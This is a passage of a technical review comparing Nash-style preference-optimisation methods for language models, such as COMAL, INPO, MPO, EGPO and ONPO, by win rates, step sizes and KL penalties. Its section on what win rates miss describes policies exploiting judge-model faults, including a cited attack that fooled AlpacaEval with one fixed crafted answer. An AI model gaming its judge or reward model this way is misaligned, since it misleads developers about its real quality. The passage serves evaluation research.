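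With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COMAL won by a wider margin, with win rates of 64.2% against INPO and 60.2% against iterative IPO. Both baselines deteriorated after six rounds at a step size of η = 500, and Liu and colleagues compared COMAL with the baselines' best checkpoints. COMAL switched to η = 10 after six rounds, but neither baseline did, so the smaller late steps may explain part of COMAL's lead.

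Liu and colleagues also ran both baselines, iterative IPO and INPO, with the small-step setting η = 10 from the start. These two runs had the same step size and number of rounds and differed mainly in the penalty, so they show how much a stronger penalty can hurt performance. INPO's τ was about 0.033, 50 times its earlier value. The best large-step checkpoint of iterative IPO beat small-step INPO in 89.2% of comparisons, but beat small-step iterative IPO in only 50.7%.

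The equilibrium condition shows why the penalty mattered so much. Suppose one response's win rate against the current policy is 10 percentage points higher than another's. At τ = 0.033, the regularised equilibrium multiplies the reference odds of the first response over the second by only e³, or about 20. If the win rates stayed the same, 18 exact updates without the penalty would multiply those odds by e¹⁸, or about 66 million. At τ = 0.0007, the regularised equilibrium multiplies them by around e¹⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of this length.

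COMAL's lead shrank when GPT-4 was the judge:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, INPO | 51.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama, iterative IPO | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Llama, COMAL | 53.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, INPO | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen, iterative IPO | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, COMAL | 42.2% | 63.0% |

Iterative IPO came first with both models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. Liu and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard compares each model with one fixed opponent, whereas COMAL aims to match or beat any opponent. Still, some of COMAL's advantage seems specific to the judge used in its training.

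The Llama model largely kept its general abilities when trained with COMAL, which does not use a fixed reference model. It solved 77.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.0% before training. Its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 66.4% to 63.3%, compared with a fall to 51.0% with ordinary DPO.

The longest runs used Qwen2-1.5B, with a different 8-billion-parameter preference model for both training and evaluation. For the first 12 rounds, COMAL was identical to INPO. INPO's progress then stalled, and Liu and colleagues reset COMAL's reference model and reduced the step size from 500 to 100. COMAL kept improving until about round 36, while INPO declined after about round 30. COMAL's best checkpoint beat INPO's only 51.3% of the time, which is within sampling error of a tie, but after all 42 rounds COMAL won 56.8% of the time. The main benefit was therefore that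 training could continue for longer without making the model worse. It is hard to separate the effect of the reset from that of the smaller steps, although INPO also declined in a separate run that used the smaller step size throughout.

### MPO and EGPO on safety prompts

MPO also updates its reference model during training. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using a preference model of the same size. They scored the results with a separate cost model, where lower scores mean safer responses. On one set of prompts, the average cost fell from 6.4 to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 over the three rounds. With GPT-4o as the judge, the final model's answer won on 79.5% of test questions and the initial model's on 9.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, so each has a standard error of several points.

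A version of MPO without self-play used the same number of prompts but reached a cost of only −4.2, about the same as MPO after one round. In another test, keeping the reference model fixed throughout did clearly worse than updating it. Both results support MPO's design, but MPO replaces the opponent and the reference model at the same time, so a better opponent and a weaker pull towards the initial model could each explain part of the gain.

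On broader tasks, the gain was small. Four rounds of MPO raised Llama-3-8B's average on six academic benchmarks from 33.2 to 33.9.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, MPO lost to EGPO, which uses a fixed reference. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safety prompts for ten epochs with these and several other methods, then compared the two best checkpoints of each. The runs used the regularised game, although their theory also covers the original one. EGPO won about 77% of comparisons with the reference model, and MPO won about 71%. Directly against MPO, EGPO won between 50.6% and 53.1%, depending on the checkpoints. The preference model that provided the training feedback also judged these comparisons.

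In the same experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested two implementations of Nash-MD, which share the same target and theory. One used their online IPO loss, and the other was the policy-gradient version from a public library. The first beat the reference model 73% of the time and the second 55%, and the first won about 71% of direct comparisons between them. This difference between implementations is far larger than the one between EGPO and MPO, so the small gap between those two is weak evidence about their targets.

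Zhou and colleagues also describe their preference model as non-transitive, because MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD directly. These results don't form a cycle, since MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference. Bradley–Terry preferences could produce the same pattern when averaged over many prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence that the cycles that motivate game methods occur in real training.

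### Methods without a fixed reference: ONPO and Direct Nash Optimization

ONPO does not use a fixed reference model. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* compares it with SPPO, which also has no KL penalty, and with two methods that have one, iterative DPO and INPO. An 8-billion-parameter preference model provided the feedback, and GPT-4 judged the results. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

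| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

Penalised INPO beat SPPO in all four columns, and unpenalised ONPO beat INPO in three of them, so the penalty alone doesn't determine the ranking. ONPO fits two policies to each batch of comparisons, so it optimises more per batch and counts the latest win rates twice. A lucky choice of the step size η is unlikely to explain ONPO's lead on Mistral, because it stayed ahead of every baseline as η varied from 67 to 200.

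Here too, dropping the penalty did not visibly harm general abilities. Mistral's average over six academic tests was 54.6 before training, 54.4 after INPO and 55.4 after ONPO.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently re-implemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which resets the reference model to the current policy in every round. It also adds answers from a stronger teacher model to the candidates and reuses some pairs from earlier rounds.

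Three rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4o was also the teacher, annotator and judge. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. In one study, an average measure of this bias was about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and 3–9% when the judge and the generator were only from the same family. When open models replaced GPT-4o as annotators, the Llama run kept 62% of its gain and the Mistral run 82%, so GPT-4o's bias towards its own style probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

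The study shows that resetting the reference every round needn't cause a collapse within three rounds. It doesn't establish whether resetting helps, because no run kept the reference fixed. Removing the teacher's answers, or the pairs from earlier rounds, lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues also ran SPPO and online DPO, and both ended with lower scores than the initial model. They draw no conclusions from these failures because they tuned only the learning rate. Each of their results comes from a single run.

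### Weak penalties and large steps

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* repeats each run three times. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard deviation between repeated runs ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points, so a difference of two or three points between single runs is little evidence that either method is better.

The paper tests DENPO, a practical version of ENPO for language models. It still has a fixed reference and a KL penalty, but adds an approximate search for informative opponents and a term that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The base model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each run lasts three rounds of 20,000 prompts. In the table, GPT-4o-mini is the judge, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

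| η | τ | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 52.0% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 57.6% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The untrained model scores 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard. With the weakest penalty, INPO ended below this starting point in every run.

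From the second row of the table to the last, η doubles each time τ is halved. The reference model therefore keeps the same weight, two-thirds, in every update, while the learned preferences have four times as much influence in the last row as in the second. INPO could have failed because the weaker penalty moved the target further from the reference model, because the larger η made the steps too large, or both. The first two rows, where only η changes, show no clear effect.

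DENPO's results suggest that step size was the larger problem. With the same η and τ, DENPO improved while INPO collapsed. Its tie to the reference model is no stronger than INPO's, so the likely reason is its stabilising term, which ties each policy to the previous one. However, DENPO also trains on one pair of responses per prompt and uses four more for comparison, while INPO draws eight and keeps the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest difference in reward. These runs can't separate the effect of sampling from the effects of the stabilising term and the opponent search.

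In the Llama experiments of Liu and colleagues, large steps caused similar damage with and without a fixed reference. INPO, which has a penalty to a fixed reference, and iterative IPO, which does not, both deteriorated after six rounds at η = 500 but were stable at η = 10. However, the version of INPO that combined small steps with a stronger penalty made little progress.

### The KL term in published training recipes

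Several published recipes for reasoning models have weakened the tie to the initial model. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero omit the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 use a procedure close to COMAL's. Both keep a KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy, which DeepSeek-R1 does every 400 steps.

These recipes mainly concern mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer, so they are weak evidence about training on human preferences. In the mathematics experiments on gradient regularisation, dropping the penalty did severe harm only when a small language model was the judge. Liu and colleagues describe how to adapt DeepSeek's procedure to preferences by replacing the reward with a win rate, but their experiments use INPO inside COMAL.

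### What win rates miss

Every judge in these experiments is a model with faults that training can exploit. Length control corrects for one of them, a preference for longer answers. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, a version of iterative DPO wrote answers averaging 2,736 characters, over 60% longer than the original Mistral model's. Adjusting for length reduced its win rate from 30.2% to 26.4%. Other faults can still be exploited under length control. Tsai and colleagues cite an attack in which a fake model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 by giving the same specially written answer to every question.

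The head-to-head tests of COMAL and EGPO use the same judge for evaluation as for training. They therefore show whether the algorithm solved the game it was given, but a policy that exploits the judge's errors would also score well.

None of these experiments measures the duality gap, which depends on the best possible opponent. A table of head-to-head win rates can only give a lower bound on it. With Llama as the base model, COMAL beat INPO 64.2% of the time and iterative IPO 60.2% of the time, so the gaps for INPO and iterative IPO are at least about 0.28 and 0.20 in the game defined by the training judge. No model in the table beat COMAL, so the table gives no positive lower bound on COMAL's gap, which could still be large.

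One could easily build a stronger opponent by sampling five responses from COMAL's final policy and submitting the one the judge ranks highest. If the judge ranked responses consistently, without noise or ties, this opponent would beat COMAL five times out of six, which implies a gap of at least 0.67. A noisy judge, or responses of nearly equal quality, would reduce that figure. Liu and colleagues' training code already samples five responses per prompt and selects the best and worst, so it could provide a much tougher test than any of the published opponents.
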